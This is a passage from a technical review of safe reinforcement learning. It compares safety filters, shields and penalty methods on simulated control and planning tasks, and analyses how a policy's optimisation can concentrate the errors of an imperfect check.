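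| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, direct loss | Policy, penalty critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadcopter | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation between obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Heating and battery control | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

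Without a remedy, building the check into the policy did clearly worse than the penalised environment on three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. With the better of its two remedies, it matched or beat the penalised environment on all four in statistical tests. Of the two, the penalty critic did better where good performance also kept the system away from its limits. The direct loss was enough in the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles. However, differentiating the projection made training roughly 3 to 12 times slower.

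A penalty for interventions also changes what the policy is trained to do. If the best permitted command is exactly at the limit, a policy whose commands vary randomly can avoid corrections only by aiming below the limit, which reduces its reward. In the pendulum task, the largest penalty weight eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the navigation task, the same weight raised the number of interventions from 84 to 97 per run and lowered the return from −34 to −48. For the quadcopter, it cut interventions from 194 to 46 and improved the return. The designer therefore has to tune this weight for each task, as with any other fixed penalty.

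Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig studied the same question on a real quadcopter in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2025), running the filter during training instead of adding it afterwards. Markgraf and colleagues report that the quadcopter experiments confirmed an earlier finding that penalties proportional to the size of the correction often work better than constant penalties or none. Oh and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that filtering can speed up training, because the policy spends less time on unsafe actions.

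### Testing policies without their check

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, ran an early large-scale test of whether a policy trained with a check learns to respect the limit by itself. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, check and training method. The simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. After training, they tested each agent 100 times, both with and without the check.

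In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and must come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. The speed limit on the way is about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and falls as the spacecraft gets closer. The table shows the share of successful dockings for PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's actions. The implicit Simplex check used here simulates the fallback controller to decide whether to intervene.

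| Training | 2D, with check | 2D, without | 3D, with check | 3D, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| No check, penalty for violations | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Check, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Check, penalty for interventions | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Check, with its corrections recorded as the agent's actions | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

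In two dimensions, agents trained with an unpenalised check succeeded in 92% of tests with the check and 34% without it. Hamilton and colleagues take such a drop as a sign of learned dependence, but agents trained without the check showed a similar drop, from 73% to 27%. The check evidently helps any agent that approaches too fast, even one trained without it. Training with the check did not make agents worse at docking without it, since 34% is slightly more than 27%. Neither group had a reason to learn the speed limit, because their rewards did not include it. The agents penalised for violations did learn it, and succeeded in 93% of tests without the check.

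The success rate can also hide an agent's dependence on the check, because breaking the speed limit does not end a run. In three dimensions, removing the check lowered the success rate of agents trained without a penalty for interventions only from 50% to 44%, but these agents then exceeded the speed limit on an average of 152 steps per run, compared with about one for agents trained with the penalty.

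That penalty solved the problem in three dimensions but not in two, where success still fell from 73% to 46%. The sizes of the penalties probably explain the difference. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 points from the score, each step above the speed limit subtracted at least 0.1, and a successful docking added 1. In two dimensions, the penalised agents still needed 108 interventions per run, which lowered their score by only about 0.11 points. In three dimensions, agents trained with an unpenalised check had an average score of −33 even with the check active. Interventions alone cannot produce such a low score, so the check must have let these agents exceed the speed limit. The penalised agents in three dimensions probably also incurred the larger speed penalty in training and learned from it.

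Across their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that training with penalties for violations and no check was consistently among the best methods when they tested agents without the check. Training with the check and penalising its interventions often did better with PPO but less well with SAC, an algorithm that also reuses data from earlier policies. Agents trained with SAC rarely docked under any method, partly because the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind. The comparison also favours violation penalties, since they were at least 100 times as large as intervention penalties. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work. If no violation is acceptable during training, they recommend using a check and penalising its interventions.

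Recording the check's correction as if the agent had chosen it worked badly with PPO. On the pendulum task, agents trained this way kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the check, but for only 65 on average without it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the corrections kept the agents from exploring enough. Another likely cause is that PPO's update formula assumes the current policy sampled the recorded action.

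*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) found that even penalties for blocked actions may not be enough. The agent plays a two-player version of the computer game Snake. While the snake moves towards the next junction, a probabilistic shield with a relative risk limit checks each turn available there. The agent learns a value for each action and takes the highest-valued one.

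Blocking can leave these values wrong. Suppose every value starts at 0, and a safe detour turns out to be worth −1 because it takes longer. The shield blocks the dangerous shortcut each time, so the agent never experiences a collision there and the shortcut's value stays at 0. Without the shield, the agent takes the shortcut because 0 is higher than −1. To prevent this, Könighofer and colleagues also tested "informed" shields, which assign a negative reward to each action they block.

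Shields improved performance during learning in every case. In most experiments, though, the final policies behaved less safely than policies trained without a shield, with both kinds of shield. The researchers conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one during operation.

### When a check costs nothing in performance

If the check does stay in place, the relevant question is how well the policy and the check perform together. Oh and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, training with a check does not reduce the best achievable performance. They consider failures that must have a probability of exactly zero, and start from the recoverable set. A perfect filter has two properties in every state of this set:

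1. It only ever executes actions after which the system is certain to remain in the set.
2. It leaves every such action unchanged.

Their theorem has three parts. First, the system never leaves the set during training, whatever the policy proposes. Second, any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision problems with discounted, bounded rewards also converges when the filter is part of the environment. Third, if the trained policy's return in the filtered environment is within some margin of the best possible, the policy and filter together are within the same margin of the best safe policy.

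The third part follows from the two properties. A policy that is already safe never triggers the filter, so it earns the same return with or without it. Any policy combined with the filter is also a safe policy. The best return in the filtered environment therefore equals the best return among safe policies.

Besides some technical conditions, the theorem has the following premises.

| Premise | Example that breaks it |
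| --- | --- |
| The filter never executes an action that could lead out of the set | A learned filter that misjudges some states |
| The filter accepts every action that is certain to stay in the set | A filter that assumes weaker brakes than the car has |
| The filter does not change over time | A shield that a program recomputes from new data during training |
| Rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time, and rewards are bounded | Customers who start to order more |
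| Every training episode starts inside the set | A car that starts too close to a wall to stop in time |
| The set is not empty | A van with normally distributed demand, which can overflow on any route |

The last example excludes chance constraints in general, because a limit that tolerates a 5% risk does not require certainty.

An over-cautious filter remains safe but may rule out the best policy, in which case training can find at most the best policy the filter allows. For example, a filter that assumes a wet road makes the car brake early on a dry one, however long the policy trains. In a far more extreme case, one of Hamilton and colleagues' barrier filters intervened at every step of a three-dimensional docking task. Agents trained with plain penalties docked in 80% of tests without this filter and 3% with it, and agents trained with the filter did no better.

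A learned filter can allow unsafe actions or block safe ones. Oh and colleagues trained two filters for a simulated car-like robot that had to reach a goal between pillars or drive along a circle inside walls. One used a network's estimate of whether the current state was safe, and it allowed some violations. The other, like Model Predictive Shielding, simulated a learned fallback controller that had to bring the robot safely to a stop, and it allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of two methods without a filter, ordinary SAC and constrained policy optimisation. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter also led to faster learning and a higher return.

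These results show that an imperfect filter can work well. The simulation-based filter may reject actions that it would accept with a better fallback controller. Its simulation also matched the test environment, so the experiment does not cover errors in the simulation.

The theorem is consistent with the problems caused by action aliasing, because it concerns the best policy that training could find, and aliasing can prevent an algorithm from finding that policy. Most deep learning algorithms for continuous commands have no convergence guarantee that could carry over to the filtered environment. Markgraf and colleagues say their own equivalence theorem offers limited practical guidance because training rarely finds an optimal policy in such problems. Their pendulum policy with a return of −177 was far from optimal.

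### When dependence matters

Dependence on a check is not necessarily a defect if the policy always runs with it. A thrust command of 1.3 is harmless if a reliable projection always lowers it to 1.0 and 1.0 is a good command in that situation. The theorem of Oh and colleagues applies to this combination of policy and filter, not to the policy alone. Training the policy to respect the limit on its own could reduce performance if the penalty keeps it too far from the limit.

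Dependence on the check is a defect if someone might later remove it, for instance to save computing time or to use the policy on another machine. It is also a defect if the check can run out of time, lose its sensor data or rely on an outdated model. In these cases, a policy that has learned the limit still provides some protection. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained with an unpenalised check needed 137 interventions per run, while those trained with plain penalties needed 0.6. If the check failed at random on one in a thousand of the occasions when it should intervene, an agent of the first kind would get a dangerous command past it about once in 7 runs, and one of the second kind about once in 1,600.

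Frequent interventions can be a problem even when the check works perfectly. A fallback controller usually performs the task worse than the policy, and constant switching between the two may wear out a machine. The check corrected the quadcopter's unpenalised policy 194 times per run, so it largely determined how the quadcopter flew.

A designer who wants a policy to work without its check should penalise violations, or interventions by the check, during training and then test the policy in a simulator with the check turned off. A low violation rate with the check active is not evidence that the policy has learned the limit. The test should count violations as well as successes and include a policy trained without the check for comparison.

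## Experiments that compare checks with penalties

A researcher's choice of settings can make either method look bad. If adding a ninth customer saves the van 6 km, a penalty of 40 km per overflow makes penalties look useless because it is too small to keep the route within its limit, but a penalty of 100 km is large enough. Similarly, a check based on Cantelli's factor makes checks look wasteful because it allows two fewer customers than a check based on the normal formula.

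### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment should test both methods in the same simulated environment, with the same starting states and disturbances. Each method needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different policies.

Researchers should tune the penalty weight and report how they chose it. Choosing the weight that gives the fewest violations can lead to a very different value than choosing the one that gives the highest reward while keeping violations within the limit. Researchers should also report the check's model and safety margin, because a check that uses the exact equations of motion has information that a penalised policy must learn from experience.

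Both arms of the experiment should measure violations in the same unit, such as the share of decisions or the share of episodes, and over the same period, either during training or afterwards. They should also use the same kind of policy. If a neural network uses the penalty and a hand-written planner uses the check, the difference in results may be due to the planner.

Ideally, researchers would vary the penalty and the margin over a wide range and compare rewards at equal violation rates. Testing a single setting of each rarely shows which method is better, because one usually earns more reward and the other violates fewer limits. None of the experiments below does all of this.

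### Inspecting a satellite

Carer and Abdin compare an adaptive penalty with two checks in their satellite inspection task. All their planners use the same mask for fuel and reachability but differ in how they keep the spacecraft out of the 30 m sphere around the satellite.

The learned policies use a Lagrange multiplier in training, with risk budgets from 1% to 20%. The comparison planners are greedy and need no training. They always fly to the permitted viewpoint that reveals the most unseen surface. One ignores the sphere. Another accepts a transfer only if its planned path stays at least 35 m from the satellite's centre, which leaves a margin of 5 m. A third simulates 12 noisy trajectories to each viewpoint and accepts the viewpoint if the estimated risk is at most 5%.

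The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated inspections per planner or training run. The whole-inspection column is calculated from the two columns before it, assuming that violations are independent.

| Planner | Violations per transfer | Transfers | Chance of a violation per inspection | Fuel (m/s) | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned, ε = 1% | 0.52% | 23.2 | 11% | 10.6 | 98.6% |
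| Learned, ε = 2% | 0.47% | 24.7 | 11% | 11.5 | 98.7% |
| Learned, ε = 5% | 1.90% | 27.7 | 41% | 13.0 | 98.5% |
| Learned, ε = 10% | 3.30% | 32.1 | 66% | 15.2 | 97.8% |
| Learned, ε = 20% | 13.28% | 32.1 | 99% | 15.4 | 98.3% |
| Greedy, no check for the sphere | 34.56% | 17.6 | over 99% | 8.6 | 97.9% |
| Greedy, 5 m margin | 1.14% | 19.2 | 20% | 9.2 | 98.2% |
| Greedy, sampled risk | 0.38% | 19.3 | 7% | 9.3 | 99.2% |

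At ε = 2%, the learned policy entered the sphere on 0.47% of transfers, less than half the rate of the planner with the 5 m margin. That rate is averaged over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But at ε = 5%, the learned policy's rate was 1.90%, higher than the planner's 1.14%. At that tolerance, the planner with the simple margin would give fewer violations, shorter inspections and lower fuel use.

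The learned policy also makes more transfers, which narrows the gap over a whole inspection. At ε = 2%, it has about 0.12 violations per inspection, slightly more than half the 0.22 for the margin.

The 2% budget limits only the average violation rate per transfer, so this policy meets it even though each inspection has roughly an 11% chance of at least one violation, or less if violations cluster in a few inspections. Keeping that chance below 2% would require a budget of about 0.08% per transfer.

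A limit on the average rate could also lead a policy to add harmless transfers, which lower the rate without removing any dangerous ones. This does not seem to have happened much, since the policies with the tightest budgets made the fewest transfers.

### A margin that ignores the length of the transfer

The 5 m margin was not a deterministic equivalent of the chance constraint, because it ignored the spread of possible outcomes, which here depends on how long the spacecraft coasts. An error of 5 mm/s in the estimated velocity, one standard deviation in the simulation, shifts the spacecraft by about 0.5 m after 100 seconds and 4.5 m after 900. A fixed 5 m margin is therefore much larger than this error on short transfers but only slightly larger on long ones.

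Carer and Abdin chose the fixed margin because they expect a mission designer to try it first, and they report only one width. That margin cut the violation rate from 34.56% to 1.14% and used an extra 0.6 m/s of fuel. A slightly wider margin, or one that grows with the coasting time, might have matched the learned policy with little extra fuel. Their result shows that the adaptive penalty can beat one uncalibrated margin.

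The planner that samples the risk did better than every learned policy on violations, coverage and fuel. Its nominal limit is 5%, but a single violation in 12 samples is already 8.3%, so a viewpoint passes only if all 12 trajectories stay outside the sphere.

However, this planner starts its simulations from the spacecraft's true position and velocity, which would not be available in practice. Carer and Abdin therefore treat its result as a bound on what sampling could achieve with perfect navigation. A usable version would have to sample from the noisy estimate. The planner may also need almost 1,200 simulated trajectories per decision, while the learned policy needs only the fuel mask and one pass through its network. Carer and Abdin argue that this difference matters on board a spacecraft, but they base the argument on the amount of simulation, not on measured times.

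Two features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from it about penalties and checks in general. No learned policy used the 5 m margin, so the planners being compared differ in both planning method and safety method. The greedy planners also finished in fewer transfers than any learned policy, which suggests that training had not found especially efficient sequences.

Taking more risk also gains little in this task, so the experiment cannot show which method gives up less performance for safety. Ten well-chosen viewpoints cover 98.5% of the visible surface, and tightening the budget from 20% to 1% lowered fuel use by about a third without reducing coverage. Carer and Abdin acknowledge that the order of viewpoints would matter more for a larger or more heavily hidden target.

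### When the task conflicts with the limit

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, chose two tasks in which the policy is rewarded for following a path that crosses a limit. In the first, a simulated vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 m to either side but must stay within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. In the second, a quadrotor flies a vertical loop whose top is 3.5 m above the ground, under a ceiling at 3 m.

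The PS2-RL method resembles Model Predictive Shielding but replaces the switch with a projection. At each step, it simulates what a fallback controller would do from the current state. It uses this simulation to derive conditions that the current command must meet to keep recovery possible, then executes the nearest command that meets them. The projection is the last layer of the policy's network during training. Reinforcement learning also trains the fallback controller, whose only task is to reach a small region where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe.

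Yun and colleagues trained ten policies for each method and tested each policy on 1,000 episodes. The table shows the typical distance from the reference path and the share of episodes without any violation.

| Method | Lane: error (m) | Lane: safe episodes | Loop: error (m) | Loop: safe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low fixed penalty | 0.53 | 1.8% | 1.00 | 47.3% |
| High fixed penalty | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
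| Lagrangian | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 2.51 | 64.2% | 10.62 | 70.0% |
| Barrier filter | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 0.68 | 97.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed fallback | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned fallback | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

In the lane task, an ideal vehicle that followed the path wherever possible and otherwise stayed at the edge of the lane would still have an error of about 0.35 m. PS2-RL with the learned fallback came fairly close, with an error of 0.53 m. The policy with the low penalty had the same error, but it left the lane in almost every episode, by as much as 8 m.

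The high penalty produced no violations in 10,000 lane episodes, and its worst violation in the loop task was 4 mm. It tracked the path better than the barrier filter in both tasks, and in the loop task it beat every check except PS2-RL with the learned fallback. The design of a check can therefore matter more than the choice between a check and a penalty.

In the loop task, the barrier filter's condition restricts only the thrust and makes no use of the quadrotor's ability to rotate, so it leaves the policy much less freedom than the real limit does. Replacing the hand-designed fallback in PS2-RL with the learned one let the quadrotor recover from 84% of the relevant states, up from 60%, and more than halved the tracking error.

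With Model Predictive Shielding, the vehicle left the lane in 2.2% of episodes, although the method's guarantee rules out violations in theory. Yun and colleagues attribute the violations to deploying the method with commands that change only at intervals, here 20 times a second. A check with correct equations can therefore fail because of how a computer runs it.

The experiment used only two fixed penalties, which gave 1.8% and 100% safe episodes in the lane task. It does not show whether an intermediate penalty would have kept the vehicle safe with a smaller error, or whether the policy would have jumped from one behaviour to the other, as the van did in the village example.

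Yun and colleagues' quadrotor experiment shows the value of training with the check, in this case a projection. When they added the projection to the policy only after training, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse than when the policy was also trained with it. When they removed the projection from a policy trained with it, no episode was safe. The projection took 0.62 milliseconds per decision, a small part of the 20 milliseconds between commands.

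### A sweep of penalty weights

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough search for a good penalty among these studies. In its simulation, a car on a city grid must reach a goal without driving into a military zone or into pedestrians, who block the shortest route during school hours. The policy chooses among four options, each of which drives the car to the next junction in one direction.

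Their shield estimates the probability that the car will complete each option safely, multiplies the policy's probability for that option by the estimate, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the policy gives 0.6 to going up, which is safe with probability 0.1, and 0.4 to going left, which is safe with probability 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the shielded probabilities are 0.14 and 0.86. The shield makes the dangerous option less likely but, unlike a mask, does not rule it out.

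Ascari and colleagues tried six fixed penalties between 0.1 and 1, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 before discounting. On a small map where the car sometimes repeats its last move by accident, every penalty led to a working policy. Total violations during training ranged from 94 to 112, with the fewest at a penalty of 0.9. The shield had 79% fewer violations than the penalised policy when it learned its estimates during the same training, and 99% fewer when it had learned them beforehand. The 79% figure is fairer because learning beforehand requires extra data.

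On a larger map, where the safe route is a long detour, no penalised policy reached the goal, although a policy without a penalty learned the task. Even the smallest penalty in the sweep, 0.1, was too large, but a lower one might have worked.

The Lagrangian method had a similar problem. Ascari and colleagues tried 16 combinations of cost limit and step size on each map. With a cost limit of zero on the larger map, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.15 reduced violations from 817 to 206, but mainly because the car no longer completed the task. Its average return fell from 0.61 to zero. Among the settings that still solved the task, the researchers chose the one with the fewest violations, 773. The shield, learning at the same time, had 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian method and also solved the task.

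Some of these violation counts are hard to compare because they are totals over 500,000 training steps, and policies can complete very different numbers of episodes in that time. A policy that waits until the 800-step time limit completes only about 625 episodes, while one that reaches the goal in 100 steps completes about 5,000. On the larger map, the policy trained with the selected penalty had only 139 violations, but it never reached the goal. Since a violation ends the episode, at least 18% of its episodes ended that way. If the Lagrangian policy completed 5,000 episodes, its 773 violations would be about 15%. The penalty policy may therefore have been no safer per episode, despite having far fewer violations in total.

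The shield also has more information than the penalised policies. The policies observe the car's coordinates and whether it is school time, while the shield also receives correct safety rules and noise-free sensor readings from the four neighbouring cells. Part of the shield's advantage may therefore come from the sensors rather than from blocking actions.

### A Lagrangian method with one setting

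*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) presents a check for systems whose equations of motion are not given. The check models the motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Like Model Predictive Shielding, it simulates a fallback controller before accepting a command, but the predicted states must stay within the limits even with a wide band of uncertainty added.

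After training, the shield kept the system safe in every test on all ten tasks. So did two versions of Model Predictive Shielding, which used the exact equations and ran without disturbances. The table compares the new shield with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a Lagrangian method on five of the tasks, with the share of safe episodes in brackets.

| Task | Shield: return | CPO: return | Lagrangian: return |
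| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole while moving the cart | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Driving out of a valley | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Passing one obstacle | 32.2 (100%) | 32.5 (100%) | 32.9 (100%) |
| Driving with a speed limit | 23.0 (100%) | 22.9 (97.4%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Hopping on one leg | 1000 (100%) | 1005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The effect of strict safety on return varies widely by task. On the moving cart, the shield avoided the violations that CPO had in 2% of episodes, but earned a fifth of CPO's return. In the valley, the shield had the highest return of any method. With a single obstacle off the direct route, both constrained methods had no violations even without a check.

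The speed-limit task casts doubt on how well the Lagrangian method was set up. The method broke the limit in every episode and still earned slightly less than the shield. A safe policy with practically the same return clearly exists, so a large enough penalty should have enforced the limit with little loss of return. Goodall reports essentially one configuration for the Lagrangian method across all tasks, with an initial multiplier of 10 and a cost limit of 0.01, while the shield's look-ahead varies with the task. These results are therefore weak evidence about what a tuned penalty could do.

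Goodall also points out that the shield starts with knowledge that CPO and the Lagrangian method lack, namely a fallback controller and a region from which that controller is safe. The shield still allowed some violations early in training, before its predictions were accurate.

For the hopping robot, the fallback controller could guarantee safety only in states very close to standing still. The shield therefore rejected the policy's command at every step, and the robot earned its 1,000 points by standing upright for 1,000 steps. The safety rate and the return both look excellent, although the learned policy never controlled the robot. A comparison should report how often the check intervenes.

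The check is also slow. Choosing one action with a look-ahead of 20 steps took about 1.7 seconds in one of the timing tests, and a version that sampled 5,000 trajectories took 36 seconds. Neither would be fast enough to balance a real pole. Carer and Abdin claim that learned policies have an advantage at decision time, but this advantage is large over some checks and negligible over others, such as the projection in PS2-RL.

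### Benchmarks for industrial planning

Most of these tests involve robots or vehicles, but *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine simulated planning problems from industry, including production scheduling, power generation, inventory management and compressor maintenance. The researchers test five algorithms, including CPO and two Lagrangian methods. The algorithms could manage some problems, but others exposed what the researchers call fundamental limitations of current methods.

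Several of the environments combine a check with a penalty. In the production problem, if a policy schedules a batch when no reactor is free, the environment reduces or cancels the batch and records a penalty. In the power problem, the environment repairs schedules that switch generators on or off too soon and penalizes the attempt.

A cost in such an environment therefore partly measures what the policy proposed, even if the environment prevented it. The studies above would record no violation for a shielded policy that proposed the same batch, because they count only executed violations. The benchmark also does not compare each environment with and without its repairs, so the effect of the repairs cannot be separated from that of the cost.

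In an earlier benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of correcting an action. Replacing a rejected action, the simplest method to build, worked better than projection or masking in their pendulum and quadrotor tests. Adding a penalty each time the check intervened improved training. For PS2-RL, by contrast, projection worked clearly better than switching to a fallback controller, although the two methods also used different fallback controllers. The best correction method probably depends on the task and the quality of the fallback.

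### What recurs and what depends on the task

Policies trained with penalties usually kept breaking the limit at a low rate. The adaptive penalty left 0.47% of satellite transfers in violation, and CPO left between 0.5% and 10% of episodes unsafe in eight of Goodall's ten tasks. There were exceptions, such as the high penalty in the lane task. Violations also occurred with checks when their margins were too thin, their estimates were still inaccurate, or their commands came too far apart.

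Strict checks often reduced the return, most of all where the fallback controller could recover from only a few states. In the loop task, a better fallback removed most of the loss. The size of the loss also depends on whether the best route runs close to the limit, as it does in the lane task. The satellite, however, can be photographed just as well from safe transfers.

The rates from one study do not transfer to another. At a rate of 0.47% per decision, a quadrotor that makes 106 independent decisions per loop would hit the ceiling in 39% of loops, whereas the policy with the high penalty hit it in 0.1% of loops.

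Researchers also tend to tune their own method most carefully, and the effort spent on the alternative varies across the four main studies.

| Study | Researchers' own method | Settings reported for the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carer and Abdin | Adaptive penalty | One fixed margin and one sampling check |
| Yun and colleagues | Projection | Two fixed penalties, a Lagrangian method and CPO |
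| Ascari and colleagues | Shield that adjusts probabilities | Six fixed penalties and 16 Lagrangian settings per map |
| Goodall | Shield with a learned model | Essentially one setting each for CPO and the Lagrangian method |

In all four studies, the researchers' own method performed best on the measure they emphasise. One study proposed an adaptive penalty and the other three proposed checks. This pattern need not reflect bad faith, since researchers know their own method best and publish it when it works. But it means the result for the competing approach in each study is a lower limit on what that approach can achieve.

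All four studies also test their checks under favourable conditions. The satellite planner samples errors from the same distribution the spacecraft simulator uses, and PS2-RL uses its simulator's own equations. The city shield has correct rules and perfect sensors, and the Gaussian process learns from the same system it is later tested on. None of these comparisons measures how a policy behaves when its check relies on incorrect information about the environment.

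## When optimisation defeats the check

A policy cannot learn to get past a check, however long it trains, if four premises hold:

1. Given correct inputs, the check accepts only safe actions.
2. Every action passes through the check before the system executes it.
3. The check's inputs describe the true situation, and the policy cannot distort them.
4. A safe alternative always exists, and the system uses it when the check rejects a proposal.

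An action is safe under a hard limit if the system can still avoid every violation afterwards, and safe under a chance constraint if the true probability of a violation is at most ε.

If the check accepts the policy's proposed action, the action is safe, because the check is correct and has correct inputs. If the check rejects it, the system executes a safe alternative. A safe action is again available in the next state, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. The argument holds for any proposed action, regardless of how the policy was trained or what reward it receives. The theorem of Oh and colleagues includes a formal version of this argument for limits that must never be broken.

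If a premise fails, the system may execute some unsafe actions, and how often it does so depends on the policy. A policy that picked at random among accepted actions would take the unsafe ones in proportion to their number. Training increases their share if they earn more reward than safe actions and the policy can find the situations where they occur. Training does not make errors unrelated to reward more frequent.

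### Customers who order together

The van's check treats customers' demands as independent. Suppose that every pair of customers on an eight-customer route actually has a correlation of 0.3. There are 28 pairs, each with a covariance of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so the variance of the total is

8 × 9 + 2 × 28 × 2.7 = 223.2

The true standard deviation is 14.9, but the check uses 8.5. It therefore computes an overflow risk of 0.9% and accepts the route, although the true risk is 9.0%.

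Now suppose that only neighbouring shops have correlated demands, because they all sell more on days with a street market. If 10% of eight-customer routes consist of such neighbours, the van overflows on 1.7% of routes, well within a budget of 5%. But neighbouring shops are also close together, so a van can fill up with little driving. A policy rewarded for full vans and short tours will learn to favour these clusters, even without information about the correlation. If their share rises to 80%, the van overflows on 7.4% of routes, although the check and the customers have not changed.

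A penalty on realised overflows would reflect the difference. At λ = 100 km, the expected penalty is 0.9 km for a route with independent customers and 9.0 km for a cluster, so training favours the cluster only if it saves more than 8.1 km. But this works only if the training simulator includes the correlation between demands. If it draws each demand independently, 0.9% of both kinds of route overflow, and the penalty has the same error as the check.

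More data on individual customers would not reveal this error. Kim and Jang prove this kind of result with a plan in which each stage uses 0 or 1 unit of a budget with equal probability. With two stages and a budget of 1, the plan exceeds the budget with probability 1/4 if the stages are independent and 1/2 if they always use the same amount. With ten stages and a budget of 9, the probabilities are 1 in 1,024 and 1/2. The average use and the distribution at each stage are the same whether or not the stages are independent, so a designer needs data on whole routes, or at least on which customers order together.

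The assumed distribution can also have the wrong shape. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that researchers commonly model total cost as normally distributed, which underestimates tail risk.

Learned checks can be wrong in places that are hard to predict. *FAITH* (2026) trains a safety filter for systems with many state variables. It explains that its proof does not guarantee the safety of the deployed controller, because the learned filter only approximates the exact one. *When World Models Lie* (2026) examines filters that rely on a learned model of the environment. Errors in that model can create blind spots that lead to violations, so the method uses feedback from the errors to adapt its safety analysis. It was tested in simulation on a car and a robot arm.

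*RECREG* (2026) warns that if a shield mistakenly lets unsafe actions through early in training, the policy may get stuck proposing unsafe actions with a high reward. It proposes changing how the policy learns the value of its actions so that this value also accounts for safety.

### Passing by luck

A check with a correct model can still accept unsafe actions if it estimates the risk from samples. Suppose a route has a true overflow risk of 8%, and the check accepts a route if at most 5 of 100 sampled days overflow. The route passes 18% of the time. If there are ten such routes and the check tests each on its own 100 days, at least one passes with probability

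1 − 0.82¹⁰ = 86%

The 8% routes that pass have an average estimated risk of 4.2%, because only those with lucky samples get through.

This is a form of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. When a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value from many, that estimate is usually too high, even if every estimate is correct on average, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, relate the effect to overfitting in machine learning, where a model does better on its training data than on new data. Kim and Jang apply it to constraints. A planner that keeps only the options whose estimated cost is within the budget tends to keep those whose cost it has underestimated.

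The effect grows with the number of candidates only if the risky routes tend to save more distance. Suppose each candidate route has a 10% chance of being risky. Risky routes have a true overflow risk of 8%, and the others 2%. The program tests each candidate on a separate set of 100 days and returns the accepted route that saves the most distance. The table shows the probability that this route is risky.

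| Candidates | Risky routes save the most distance | Savings unrelated to risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | 84% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2% |

With 100 candidates, only 2% of accepted routes are risky, so an audit of randomly chosen accepted routes would find little wrong with the check. But the route the program uses is risky in 84% of cases.

A separate guarantee for each route does not prevent the optimizer's curse. If each of ten independent risk estimates has a 5% chance of being too low, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is too low. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) therefore distinguishes a guarantee for any single decision fixed in advance from one that covers all decisions at once, and only the second kind limits the curse.

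Very small risk budgets make the problem worse because a sample often contains no violations even when the true risk is several times the budget.

### Errors at the chosen decisions

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how much optimisation concentrates a check's errors. They used conventional optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, but in both cases a program searches for the best decision that a fixed check accepts. Their three problems were a chemical reactor that had to produce enough benzene, a plant that needed a minimum product flow, and a water network that needed enough pressure at every junction. For each problem, a slow simulator could determine whether a design met the requirement, and a fast learned approximation of the simulator served as the check.

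The researchers added a safety margin using split conformal prediction, a standard method. The program compares the approximation with the simulator on random designs and sets a margin that covers the error on about 90% of them. This guarantee applies to new random designs, so it does not cover designs the optimiser chooses deliberately.

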